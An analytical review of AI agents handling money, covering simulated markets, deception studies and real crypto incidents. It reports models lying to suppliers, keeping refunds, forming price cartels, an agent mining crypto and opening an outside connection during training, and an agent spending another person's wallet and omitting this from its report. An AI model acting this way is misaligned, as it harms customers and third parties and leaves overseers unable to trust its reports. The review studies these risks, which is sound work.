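The other simulation, The Lemon Market, has twelve buyers and twelve sellers of used cars. One fraudster runs up to nine of the seller identities and advertises poor cars as good ones. A poor car is worth $5,000 to a buyer, so someone who pays $30,000 for one loses $25,000. Buyers rate each purchase. Once fewer than 30 per cent of an identity's recent ratings are positive, the fraudster abandons it and opens a new one with a score of 80 per cent.

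Because the researchers scripted this fraud, the experiment tests whether models can avoid being cheated but not whether they would choose to cheat. With three false identities, the fraudster took less than 5 per cent of the market's revenue. With nine, it made up three-quarters of the sellers but took only 10 to 17 per cent of revenue, depending on the buyers' model. Honest sellers lost business too, because cautious buyers made about six bids a round instead of ten. In a test with six false identities, the fraudster's share of revenue fell by about 30 per cent when buyers were prompted to compare the price with the claimed quality and the seller's record.

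### Training an agent to keep the market standing

Since prompts helped only under easy conditions, Karten and colleagues trained a model with nine billion parameters, Qwen 3.5 9B. They used REINFORCE++, a form of reinforcement learning, which works by trial and reward:

1. The model learns the format of a valid answer from 500 invented examples.
2. It plays through a market against frozen copies of the original model.
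3. Training makes its actions more likely if the episode went better than expected, and less likely if it went worse.
4. As results improve, the market gets harder. Fewer firms have the price-holding instruction, or the fraudster has more identities.

The quantity that training tries to reduce, averaged over the model's actions, is

−A · log π(a|s) + 0.2 · (log π(a|s) − log π₀(a|s))²

where A is how much better than expected the episode went, π(a|s) is the trained model's probability of action a in situation s, and π₀(a|s) is the original model's. The first part rewards success. The second keeps the model close to its starting point, so that it does not forget how to reason or write.

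The square ensures that the model is penalised for drifting away. Suppose training halves the probability of some action. Without the square, the second part would be 0.2 × log 0.5, or about −0.14. Because training minimises the total, this negative value would reward the drift. With the square, the same change adds a penalty of about 0.10. The researchers found that the unsquared version made training collapse.

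In The Crash, the share of firms that survived rose from 21 to 87 per cent during training. The survival rate of untrained rivals also rose, from 0 to 68 per cent. The price settled near $2, twice the unit cost. The gain was smaller in The Lemon Market, where the share of fraudulent sellers that the model avoided rose from 88 to 92 per cent.

The researchers also combined stability, fraud detection, market survival and profit into one score between 0 and 1. The trained model scored 0.79, compared with 0.47 before training, 0.60 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.38 for GPT-5.4. Only the trained model had practised these two games, so its lead over much larger models is weak evidence of how they would do after the same practice. Low prices in The Crash don't raise the score, so a firm can still look well aligned while charging buyers double. Nobody has yet tested the trained model against rivals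 that adapt to it.

### Learning from a lost bid

Agents can also change their behaviour without training, by reviewing what happened and rewriting their instructions. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as bidders for contracts in 50 scenarios. Each bidder had a private profile of its real skills, costs and timelines. GPT-4o played the client and saw only what the bidders said. A second copy of GPT-4o also saw the profiles and counted the false claims.

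The table shows what happened when the instructions did not mention deception. "After" means after a single round of reflection.

| Model | Bids won, before and after | Sessions with a false claim, before and after | Turns with a false claim, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 8%, 44% | 88%, 94% | 52%, 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4%, 20% | 84%, 92% | 40%, 60% |
| Kimi K2 | 2%, 32% | 88%, 92% | 44%, 56% |
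| GPT-5 | 6%, 48% | 94%, 98% | 64%, 78% |
| Grok 4 | 10%, 40% | 86%, 90% | 36%, 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4%, 36% | 90%, 96% | 54%, 70% |

All six models made false claims in most sessions before they had any experience of losing, and they lied more often afterwards. When models that hadn't been steered towards deception later assessed their own statements, they identified every session that the auditor had marked as deceptive, so their false claims weren't simply confusion. Models that the researchers had steered towards deception sometimes denied it. Gemini, for instance, recognised only 67 per cent of its deceptive sessions.

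It is less clear that the lies won the contracts, because reflection can also teach an agent to answer the client's concerns or write a better proposal. When the researchers steered reflection towards honesty, Gemini won every bid and the share of turns with a false claim fell to roughly 40 per cent. But the number of false claims per session rose to more than five, from about 3.7 under neutral reflection. *Evolving Deception* treats that rise as a sign of more intense rhetoric, but it defines the figure as a count of distinct deceptive claims.

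The paper also argues that deception transfers better than honesty to new situations. In nine new scenarios, Qwen won every contract when its reflection had been steered towards deception, and 67 per cent when it had been steered towards honesty. If each scenario counts once, the difference is three contracts. The paper's claim that deception is "evolutionarily stable" also goes beyond the evidence, because each agent revised its strategy only once.

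### A simulated year with a vending machine

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the second version of Vending-Bench, a test by the safety company Andon Labs. In this version, a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. It orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. The main score is an average over five runs. In a separate version called Arena, several models compete at the same location.

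Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,017, compared with $5,478 for Gemini 3 Pro. Inc. reports that Andon Labs found Claude lied to suppliers about exclusivity and to customers about refunds. It once offered a customer $3.50 back and then decided not to pay. It kept track of the savings from "refund avoidance", according to Radio Royal, and in Arena it organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also raised its Kit Kat price by 75 per cent when a rival ran short, though raising prices during a shortage is ordinary commerce, unlike keeping a customer's refund.

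Later rounds do not show a steady link between profit and dishonesty:

- In April 2026, GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 in Arena with clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and refused refunds. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) attributes this summary to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes GPT-5.5. He was citing Andon Labs' results.
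- In May, Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) adds that it still joined price cartels, but less often.
- In June, Claude Fable 5 went back to deceptive negotiation. It told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted less, which was untrue. In a separate set of business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 for Opus 4.8, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*.

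Two months after the Opus 4.8 round, Andon Labs put Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 in competition and let them email each other under pseudonyms. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 finished with a record average of $11,182 and invented supplier bids during the test.

In a TechCrunch report recounted by Reece (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that it and its rivals charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost each of them $1.50 a bottle. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. This deceived its rivals but saved its customers a cent compared with the cartel price. A single count of misconduct can hide the difference between deceiving rivals and harming buyers.

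Opus 5 broke such agreements 11 times, Sol twice and Kimi K3 once, according to TechFeed. After abandoning a deal with Kimi K3, Opus 5 said nothing for a week while Kimi K3 lost business to two cheaper rivals. It also moved into wholesale supply without being told to, and offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. It ignored complaints that deserved a refund, though it did not falsely promise one.

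### Losing money without lying

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small automated store in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It was instructed to generate profits and told that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It lost money because its mistakes compounded and customers talked it into discounts, as IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) explains.

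Calling a model dishonest requires evidence that it had the correct information and misled someone anyway. Opus 4.6's notes about the savings from unpaid refunds meet that standard. Opus 5's ignored complaints might not, since a badly organised agent could also leave complaints unanswered. The bankruptcies in The Crash look like poor judgement, because the firms destroyed their own income.

The owner of a shop that loses money has every reason to fix it, as Knight Capital had with its software fault. In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs introduced a newer model, new instructions, more tools and additional roles, and the business improved. IntuitionLabs notes that nobody can tell which change helped, because they were made together. An owner has no such reason to fix an agent whose lies bring in money. A more capable model may also lie more convincingly, so improvements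 in competence could leave dishonesty as the larger problem.

### Would they do the same in a real market?

Some of the instructions were extreme. In Vending-Bench, Opus 4.6 was told to do whatever it took, according to Radio Royal, so it is hardly surprising that it misbehaved. But less extreme instructions also affected models in other experiments. A single sentence about profitability changed o4-mini's judgement, and El and Zou's models made more false claims in most settings even when told to be truthful. Project Vend's milder request for profits led to no reported fraud, though the model was older and less capable.

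Simulated customers are also easy to exploit because they can't sue, return the goods or warn their friends. Those in *Moloch's Bargain* saw only the message and couldn't check it. El and Zou accept that real users might use outside knowledge to punish false claims, and they point out that US law already prohibits deceptive sales practices. When they showed real people pairs of product descriptions, people chose the trained Llama model's version 520 times out of 925. This is good evidence that its persuasiveness carries over to humans, but it doesn't show that buyers would still be fooled after the product arrived. Ying and colleagues also admit that their bidding game leaves out long-term reputation. These simulations may be more realistic for blockchain sellers, who can easily adopt new identities, than for a company with a name to protect.

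Models may also behave badly because they recognise a game. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that the models in the Opus 5 round knew they were in a simulation and competing with other models. Deception in a game, as in poker, need not carry over to real business. Andon Labs' co-founder, Lukas Petersson, replies that nobody has established that models can reliably tell a simulation from real business, as people can with a video game. The same problem affects reassuring results. TechFeed points out that five days before Andon Labs published its findings on Opus 5, Anthropic had reported that the model had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. The two tests put the model in different situations, and a model that recognises a safety audit may behave better during it.

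Finally, language models graded much of the conduct, although the simulation counted bank balances and bankruptcies directly. Grading errors matter most when the behaviour is rare. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged 1% of honest sales pitches, it would raise about ten false alarms in El and Zou's set of 1,024, while Llama's reported increase with the first audience amounts to about three pitches. El and Zou checked 100 of GPT-4o's labels by hand, but only 20 of them concerned sales, too few to rule out an error rate of 1%. The grading in *The Profit Alignment Problem* is more reliable. Its panel of three models agreed with two human reviewers about as well as the reviewers agreed with each other, and the result barely changed when the panel could no longer see the reasoning of the models it was grading.

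## What have agents with their own wallets done so far?

Since 2024, developers have given language-model agents wallets containing real money, so not all the evidence comes from simulations anymore. Many people have lost money on these projects, mostly by buying tokens named after an agent rather than through the agent's own trades. None of the five best-known incidents clearly shows an agent harming other people because its owner told it to make money.

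### Do the agents really trade?

Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026), in *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, started with more than 1,900 crypto projects labelled as AI and classified 1,035 of them as trading or investment agents. At this stage they accepted each project's own claim to use AI, because they wanted to test such claims later. They then picked ten for a closer look, favouring large projects and a mix of strategies. Only three of the ten actively traded with pooled money. Two moved deposits between services that pay a return, and five gave advice or simulated trades. The ten are not a random sample, so these proportions are weak evidence about the other thousand or so projects.

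It is hard to tell whether even those three trade by themselves. A ledger shows which wallet signed a transaction, but not whether a program or a person decided on it. Four of the ten projects had public wallet addresses, and Yu and colleagues could not confirm for any of the four that the agent had acted alone. The published code of ElizaOS, a popular toolkit for building agents, doesn't show whether a particular agent trades by itself either, because trading is an optional add-on and each team keeps its own settings private.

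Yu and colleagues therefore relied partly on interviews with core contributors to ElizaOS and to Virtuals Protocol, a platform where people had launched over 17,000 agents by September 2025. The Virtuals team said that most agents were basic connections to other services and few could do advanced trading. The Eliza team said that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight. Both teams had reason to exaggerate their products' abilities, which makes these admissions more credible, but they are still the opinions of a few people. The study shows that autonomy is mostly unproven but does not rule it out.

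### Who lost the $191.7 million?

Many of these projects sell their own token. Buyers usually hope that its price will rise if the agent does well, but the token does not necessarily give them a claim on the money the agent manages. The most valuable project, ai16z, had tokens worth $2.7 billion at their peak, but its treasury never held more than $23 million.

Yu and colleagues analysed 11 such treasuries on the Solana blockchain and the 925,323 wallets that had held the projects' tokens. By the end of February 2026, the treasuries had gained a net $34.3 million and the token holders had lost a net $191.7 million. The net results in the table are calculated from the average result per wallet.

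| Project | Wallets | Wallets that lost money | Net result for token holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| ai16z | 323,320 | 67% | −$4.5 million |
| Truth Terminal | 287,946 | 54% | +$24.1 million |
| Zerebro | 222,433 | 66% | +$8.4 million |
| Big PharmAI | 27,104 | 64% | −$23.7 million |
| Aiccelerate DAO | 9,982 | 78% | −$165.8 million |
| Six others | 54,538 | 62% | −$30.2 million |

Aiccelerate DAO had about 1 per cent of the wallets but accounted for 87 per cent of the net loss. The typical holder elsewhere lost very little. The median result was a loss of $3.93 for ai16z and one cent for Truth Terminal.

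Holders' total gains and total losses were also each much larger than the net loss. The top 1 per cent of profitable wallets, 2,590 in all, made $1.81 billion, or 81.4 per cent of all gains. Total gains were therefore about $2.2 billion and total losses about $2.4 billion, so most of what some holders lost, on paper or in cash, corresponds to what others gained.

These figures are rough because Yu and colleagues inferred trades from daily balances, treating every increase as a purchase at that day's price and every decrease as a sale. Suppose a project gives someone 1,000 tokens when the price is $2. Yu and colleagues would count this as a $2,000 purchase. If the price then falls by 93 per cent, the average fall for these tokens, the recipient appears to have lost $1,860, even though they paid nothing. The project appears to have sold the tokens for $2,000. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that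 they cannot distinguish gifts from purchases.

The largest loss recorded for an Aiccelerate DAO wallet was $56.7 million, about a fifth of the peak value of all the project's tokens. Such a wallet could belong to the project itself or to an exchange that holds tokens for many customers.

The results also can't show how a typical agent performs. All 11 treasuries were on one blockchain and had a visible record of trading, and the study period covered a single boom and bust. Yu and colleagues left out every agent on Virtuals Protocol because users there must first buy a shared token, which makes their holdings hard to attribute to a particular agent.

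They also do not show that agents took the $191.7 million. Treasuries held different assets from the token holders, and their results often differed. For example, Truth Terminal's treasury lost money while its token holders as a group gained. The whole market also fell during the study, with SOL dropping 54 per cent from peak to trough. Hype about AI probably did more harm here than any agent's trading.

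### Five incidents

Individual incidents provide better evidence about what agents themselves do. The five below differ in both their cause and the agent's instructions.

| Incident | Main cause | Loss | Agent's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobstar Wilde, February 2026 | Error | Tokens valued at $250,000 to $450,000 | Turn $50,000 into $1 million |
| AIXBT, 2025 | Manipulation by an outsider | About $100,000 in ETH | Comment on crypto markets |
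| Alibaba's research agent, 2025 | Unclear, possibly a step towards another goal | Computing time | Training tasks |
| OpenAI's research model, June 2026 | A step towards another goal | Test tokens of little value | Update and test a trading app |
| Truth Terminal, from 2024 | Closest to the pursuit of revenue | Losses for many token buyers | Post on social media |

### Lobstar Wilde's mistaken gift

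Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, launched an agent called Lobstar Wilde in February 2026. He gave it an X account and a wallet with $50,000 of SOL, and told it to make no mistakes. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, strangers soon created a meme coin called LOBSTAR and gave the agent 5 per cent of the supply. The agent regularly sent small amounts to people who asked for help.

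One user said his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL, about $300, for treatment. The agent tried to send the user roughly that much in LOBSTAR tokens, but sent its entire holding of more than 52 million.

Pash later explained that the agent's session had crashed because a tool's name was too long, and that the software had not saved the agent's recent memory. After the restart, the agent still had its notes and its habit of giving tokens away, but no record of the tokens it already held. It bought a small amount of LOBSTAR, checked the balance, mistook all 52 million tokens for the new purchase and sent them.

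Others suspected a misplaced decimal. Cryptoast's *Un agent IA envoie (in)volontairement plus de 440 000 dollars en cryptomonnaies* reports that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens, almost exactly a thousandth of what it sent. That ratio would be an odd coincidence if Pash is right, though somebody may have calculated the smaller figure from the larger one. Either way, the transfer was an error, and so much larger than intended that a simple spending cap would have stopped it.

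Reports differ on what the tokens were worth. Cryptoast values them at $250,000 when the agent sent them and at more than $440,000 after the price rose. SolanaFloor puts them at $441,000 at the time of the transfer and almost $550,000 later. The agent's post supports the lower value, but it also put the intended gift at $4, so its figures are unreliable.

Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, value the transfer at $450,000 and say it raised the price of SOL by 32 per cent. They appear to have named the wrong token. Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) reports that the rise was in the price of LOBSTAR, which is far more plausible because SOL is the currency of an entire blockchain.

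The recipient got only about $40,000. SolanaFloor reports that he sold everything within fifteen minutes, while Cryptoast and Whale Alert report that he sold only part. If he sold all $441,000 worth of tokens into a single pool for $40,000, the constant-product formula implies that the pool held only about $44,000 of the other asset before the sale. The quoted value of a thinly traded token can greatly overstate both what an agent owns and what it has lost.

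The mistake may have helped the agent. LOBSTAR's total market value reached about $13 million within a day, and people traded $42 million of it. Trading fees and renewed interest raised the value of the agent's wallet above $300,000 by the end of the weekend. Some traders suspected a publicity stunt, though none of these reports offers evidence that the agent planned it. Anyone who bought LOBSTAR in the excitement took a risk, but the agent's goal of making a million dollars did not cause the transfer.

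### AIXBT and its control panel

In 2025, AIXBT, a popular agent that comments on crypto markets, sent about 55 ETH (roughly $100,000) to an attacker. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* reports that the agent did so after receiving two "malicious replies". Marino and Juels describe the theft as command injection, in which an attacker gets a system to carry out planted instructions.

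The agent's maintainer, who uses the name 0rxbt, denied that anyone had manipulated the agent and blamed unauthorised access to its dashboard. These accounts can both be true if the attacker broke into the dashboard and used it to give the agent the two replies. If the attack required access to the dashboard, the owner mainly needs better password and account security, but if anyone can persuade the agent to send money through public messages, the model needs better judgement or less authority.

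In either case, whoever owned the wallet bore the loss and, like Knight Capital, had a reason to prevent another.

### The Alibaba agent that mined cryptocurrency

Researchers at Alibaba were using reinforcement learning to train a language-model agent called ROME to write software and use tools. Their paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), reports that a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining.

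The researchers first suspected a configuration mistake or a break-in. When the alerts kept recurring, they compared the times of the alerts with the training records. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code, and the logs showed that the agent itself had started the relevant steps. Without being instructed to, it had used Alibaba's processors for mining and, in one instance, opened a connection to an outside computer that could have let someone bypass the firewall.

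Marino and Juels write that the agent opened hidden connections in order to mine. The first-hand account reports the connection and the mining as separate observations and does not say that one was a means to the other.

The Alibaba researchers call these actions "instrumental side effects". An instrumental action helps achieve some other goal, but the researchers say the task did not require the mining, and they do not explain how it could have helped. The agent may have been pursuing some goal that training had accidentally rewarded, or it may have reproduced commands from its training data. The account of the incident gives neither the amount mined nor the wallet that would have received it, so there is no evidence that the agent was trying to make money. The mining used Alibaba's computing time.

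### OpenAI's test-wallet case

The link between a model's task and its taking of tokens is much clearer in an incident at OpenAI on 26 June 2026. An internal model had to update a crypto trading app and run the app's contracts on Sepolia, a test version of Ethereum. Sepolia charges network fees in test tokens that have little or no value elsewhere. According to Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*, the model was a version of GPT-5.6 Sol in training, and OpenAI had not given it a funded wallet or permission to spend from any account it found.

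The model failed to get free test tokens, then found somebody else's account that it could use. Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* quotes parts of the model's reasoning about whether using the money was ethical. The model concluded that the funds were effectively abandoned and worthless, and went ahead.

The model finished the task, but its final report left out that it had used another person's account and spent the balance. Anyone who relied on the report would have been misled. Engadget describes the omission as hiding the act, which may be too strong, because the reasoning Protos quotes doesn't show a decision to conceal it.

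Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* that OpenAI discovered the incident only on 25 September, when it audited earlier runs. OpenAI has since added protections against internet access in such tests and expanded its monitoring.

The financial harm was almost nil. OpenAI was more concerned that the model had relied on its own judgement that nobody would be hurt instead of getting the account holder's permission. An agent that reasons this way could cause serious losses if it misjudges what an account is worth or whether anyone still uses it. This could happen even without a revenue goal, if the agent's task costs money.

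### Has a revenue goal caused harm?

The closest example is Truth Terminal, a chatbot created by Andy Ayrey, a researcher in New Zealand. He gave it an account on X, where it attracted a following. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. In October 2024, a stranger launched a meme coin called GOAT, which the bot promoted. Marino and Juels report that this promotion raised the value of the GOAT in the bot's wallet to over $1 million.

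An agent that advertises a token while holding some has a conflict of interest. In Yu and colleagues' data, about 155,000 wallets linked to Truth Terminal's token lost money. But there is no sign that Ayrey gave the bot a profit target, and nobody has shown how much its posts contributed to the price rise or the later losses. It is also unclear how autonomous the bot was. Yu and colleagues include it among their 11 treasuries, but they found no public address from which to verify its trades.

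None of these five cases clearly shows a revenue goal causing harm to other people. Lobstar Wilde was the only agent with an explicit target for making money, and it gave money away by mistake. Marino and Juels, who argue that access to cryptocurrency creates new kinds of AI harm, illustrate the danger with a hypothetical agent that is told to increase its holdings and launches a pyramid scheme.

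None of these five cases shows a revenue goal leading an agent to harm others, but that is weak reassurance. The cases came to light because an agent's mistake or a theft was visible, or because a company published its own findings. Someone whose agent profits at strangers' expense has good reason to say nothing. The sandwich bots described earlier show a revenue goal causing harm, and a few of them could use a language model without outsiders knowing. Language models have also lied for profit in simulated businesses, so the lack of a public case may partly reflect how few agents trade on their own so far.

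### What could agents take from faulty contracts?

A programming mistake in a smart contract may let an outsider withdraw users' money. Finding such mistakes used to take skilled people a long time. Several research groups have tested whether language-model agents can find them, using private copies of blockchains so that nobody loses real money.

Anthropic's benchmark, SCONE-bench, published in December 2025, measures success in dollars. It contains 405 contracts that people attacked between 2020 and 2025. Across ten models, agents found a working attack on about half of them. Some of that success may come from memory, since the models' training data could include reports of old attacks. On contracts attacked after the models' training data ended, three models together produced attacks worth $4.6 million.

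Anthropic's researchers also ran agents on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. The agents found two new flaws, which an attacker could have exploited to take $3,694 in total. Running GPT-5 cost $3,476 in model fees, or $1.22 per contract, so the attacker would barely have broken even. That margin improves as models become cheaper or more capable.

OpenAI's EVMbench, built with the investment firm Paradigm and published in February 2026, tests agents on flaws that professional auditors had found. GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 72 per cent of them, compared with 32 per cent for GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. Agents did better at draining a contract than at listing all its flaws or repairing them. One likely reason is that an attacking agent has a clear measure of success, since it can keep trying until its balance goes up.

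These benchmarks measure whether agents can carry out attacks when told to. An agent told only to make money might never try. Real attackers would also face rivals, monitoring and the risk of arrest. But the models tested are no longer the strongest available, so the results may understate what current agents can do.

Defenders can use the same ability to look for flaws in a contract before anyone deposits money in it. After launch, though, attackers may have a financial advantage, because they keep everything they take, while an honest searcher receives a reward of perhaps a tenth of the money at risk. Gervais and Zhou, who built an attack-finding agent called A1, estimated that an attacker can profit from searching when a flaw is worth about $6,000, but an honest searcher needs one worth about $60,000.

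## Who can stop an agent on a blockchain, and who answers for it?

When an agent drains a faulty contract or sells people worthless tokens, somebody can usually switch it off, but undoing its trades is much harder. Compensation depends mainly on whether the victims can find a person or company that ran the agent.

### Why a blockchain might make an agent more dangerous

Marino and Juels imagine an agent whose operator tells it to grow its cryptocurrency holdings however it sees fit. The agent launches a smart contract that runs a pyramid scheme, paying earlier members with later members' money. If each member must recruit two others before being paid, 1,023 people have joined after ten rounds, and the latest 512 have received nothing. Whenever such a scheme stops, more than half of its members lose what they paid in.

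Marino and Juels trace the danger to four properties of blockchains. Sovereignty means that no bank or government stands between the payer and the recipient. Immutability means that nobody can normally alter a transaction or contract once the network has accepted it. Pseudonymity means that the ledger shows addresses but not names. Trustlessness means that strangers can deal without relying on each other's honesty, because a contract pays automatically when its conditions are met. Marino and Juels derive three kinds of harm from these properties.

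| Harm | Where it comes from | In the pyramid scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Sovereignty and immutability | The contract keeps taking deposits, even after somebody shuts down the agent |
| Anonymity | Pseudonymity | Investigators cannot tell which agent wrote the contract, or how many others run similar ones |
| Automaticity | Trustless transactions | The agent can use the proceeds to hire helpers, who know that the contract will pay them |

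The helpers could be criminals, or honest firms that rent out computers and don't know their customer is an agent.

Forsage, a scheme that Marino and Juels cite, was a set of smart contracts that people launched on Ethereum in 2020. US prosecutors say that it took in about $340 million, that more than 80 per cent of investors in its Ethereum programme got back less ether than they put in, and that over half never received a payment. Regulators in the Philippines and Montana ordered the promoters to stop, but the contracts kept running. In 2023, a grand jury in Oregon indicted the four founders, who had promoted the scheme openly.

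Immutability was therefore an obstacle years before language-model agents had wallets, and the authorities worked around it by pursuing people. Marino and Juels anticipate the objection that they are describing familiar harms with a new executor. They reply that agents can operate at a larger scale, make mistakes and adopt intermediate goals that nobody gave them. These differences support a worry about more schemes with fewer identifiable people behind them, but they are weaker support for the claim that the harms are "categorically new".

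### Does a wallet make an agent independent?

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) rejects the popular claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. Over two dozen researchers wrote the review for the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), an academic research group, and they distinguish two kinds of autonomy. An agent has intelligence autonomy if it acts on its own perception and learning, and execution autonomy if nobody can tamper with it or shut it down. A wallet provides neither, only automation that lets the agent pay without asking a person each time, which an ordinary bank's software could also allow. The owner of Lobstar Wilde, for instance, could have switched it off at any time, though he could not have recovered the tokens it gave away.

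The same survey warns of "unstoppable autonomous agents", which somebody might deploy deliberately or which might escape from a service and copy themselves. These two positions are compatible, because an agent would become unstoppable by controlling the computers it runs on. Allen and colleagues cite experiments in which existing models copied themselves on the machine they were already using. In separate tests, models completed many, but not all, of the steps needed to spread to outside computers, and they struggled most with identity checks. Newer models may do better, so those tests are a poor guide to how long the obstacle will last.

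Juels co-edited the survey and co-wrote the earlier paper, so the agreement between the two works about the danger is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

### Who can still intervene

Several kinds of company and individual can interrupt an agent or its contract. The pyramid scheme shows what each of them could stop.

| Who | What they can stop | What they cannot stop |
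|---|---|---|
| The host of the agent's computers | The agent | The contract |
| The provider of the language model | The agent's planning | The contract, and transactions that the agent has already signed |
| An exchange | Withdrawals from accounts it holds | Payments between other wallets |
| A stablecoin issuer | Movement of its own token from a given address | Movement of other tokens |
| The contract's administrator | The contract, if its code allows a pause or a change | The agent |

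The contract would keep collecting money even if the agent were shut down, and the agent could write another if only the contract were paused. Stopping the harm may therefore require action by two or more of these parties, possibly in different countries.

Cloud and model providers still have considerable power. *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026) describes a failure at Amazon's cloud service in October 2025 that took down Coinbase, Robinhood and other trading platforms within minutes, while Bitcoin and Ethereum kept running. An agent that depends on a commercial cloud service or a company's hosted model is vulnerable in the same way.

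Stablecoin issuers can act directly on the ledger, because their contracts let them freeze tokens at any address. According to AMLBot's *Stablecoin Freezes 2023–2025*, Tether froze $3.29 billion of its token, USDT, at 7,268 addresses in those three years, while Circle froze $109 million of USDC at 372. This power considerably limits how sovereign an agent can be, especially one that pays by x402, where nearly all the value moves in USDC.

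A token issuer can freeze stolen funds quickly. The Paypers' *Tether freezes USD 1.5 bln in USDT after Binance hack* (2026) reports Tether's account that it froze more than $1.5 billion within 30 minutes after an attack on the exchange Binance on 29 October 2026. Tether also says that it has frozen more than 7 billion USDT in total and returned about 1.2 billion of it, roughly 17 per cent, to owners and law enforcement. A freeze stops a thief from using the money, but the victim recovers nothing until the issuer replaces the tokens.

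Freezes also suit large thefts better than small ones. The average frozen USDT address in AMLBot's count held about $450,000. A sandwich attack on Ethereum usually takes a little over $100 and ends within seconds.

A contract that automatically rewards a crime still depends on an oracle to report the crime, and the oracle may refuse. Allen and colleagues think a language model could confirm the crime by reading the news, but that its safety measures would struggle to detect the abuse. A question about a news story can look harmless unless the model also sees what the contract does with the answer.

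### The reversal of the DAO theft

If nobody in the table can help, the people who run the network can change the ledger. They did so after the theft of more than $50 million from The DAO.

On 17 June 2016, an attacker took about 3.6 million ether from The DAO, over 4 per cent of all ether in existence. The DAO's own rules then locked the money in a separate contract for about a month, which gave others time to react. Developers wrote a new version of Ethereum's software that kept the record of the theft on the ledger but transferred the ether to a refund contract, where The DAO's investors could claim it. Most miners and exchanges adopted the new version on 20 July.

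Some people refused to switch because they believed contracts should run as written, whatever the result. They kept the old version going, and the network split into Ethereum and Ethereum Classic. Everyone who had held ether had coins on both networks, and the attacker kept the stolen coins on Ethereum Classic. Some exchanges lost coins because a payment signed for one network was also valid on the other. Ethereum Classic had far less computing power protecting it, and in 2019 and 2020 attackers rewrote parts of its ledger to spend the same coins twice.

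The decision's legitimacy was also doubtful. In an informal vote weighted by holdings, 87 per cent supported the change, but the voters held less than 6 per cent of all ether. Many supporters had money in The DAO.

Ethereum's community has since turned down similar requests. In November 2017, a user accidentally disabled code that many wallets shared, which locked up more than 500,000 ether. A proposal to recover the ether failed the following year. When thieves took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, some people called for a reversal, but developers explained that it was no longer practical. The stolen ether was not locked, and undoing the theft would have disrupted huge numbers of unrelated trades. The 2016 rescue worked because the sum was enormous and the thief had to wait. Victims of an agent that takes small amounts from many people could not expect a similar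 rescue.

### Owners and deployers

An agent's owner is the most obvious person to hold responsible. Wu notes that existing regulation can assign responsibility to a company that deploys an agent. Contract law takes a similar position. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, allows programs to form binding contracts even if no person reviewed the terms.

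An owner's knowledge or intent is harder to establish. In 2017, a fault at the exchange Quoine led the trading firm B2C2's program to sell ether for 10 bitcoin each, about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled for B2C2 in 2020. Most of the judges decided whether the firm had knowingly exploited a mistake by considering what its programmer had in mind when he wrote the program. This makes sense for a program with fixed rules, but the programmer of a learning agent may never have thought about the strategy it later found.

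Since 1 January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm or did not cause it. In the European Union, new product liability rules cover software sold after 9 December 2026. These rules apply to injury, damaged property and lost data but exclude purely financial losses, so they are unlikely to help somebody who lost money to a trading agent.

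### Developers and the Tornado Cash rulings

An agent's developer may be easier to find than its owner. The best-known cases about developers concern Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts on Ethereum that makes payments harder to trace. The US Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022, saying criminals had laundered billions of dollars through it.

Users challenged the sanctions and won. In November 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury's power to block property does not cover contracts that nobody can change, control or keep others from using, because they are not property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. An unchangeable pyramid-scheme contract might also fall outside the sanctions law, leaving the government to pursue the people involved.

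Prosecutors had more success against Tornado Cash's developers. A Dutch court convicted Alexey Pertsev of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to more than five years in prison. It rejected the argument that the software ran by itself, reasoning that it did what its makers had designed it to do. Pertsev appealed. In New York, a jury convicted Roman Storm in August 2025 of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the charges of money laundering and breaking sanctions. Storm asked the judge to overturn the verdict.

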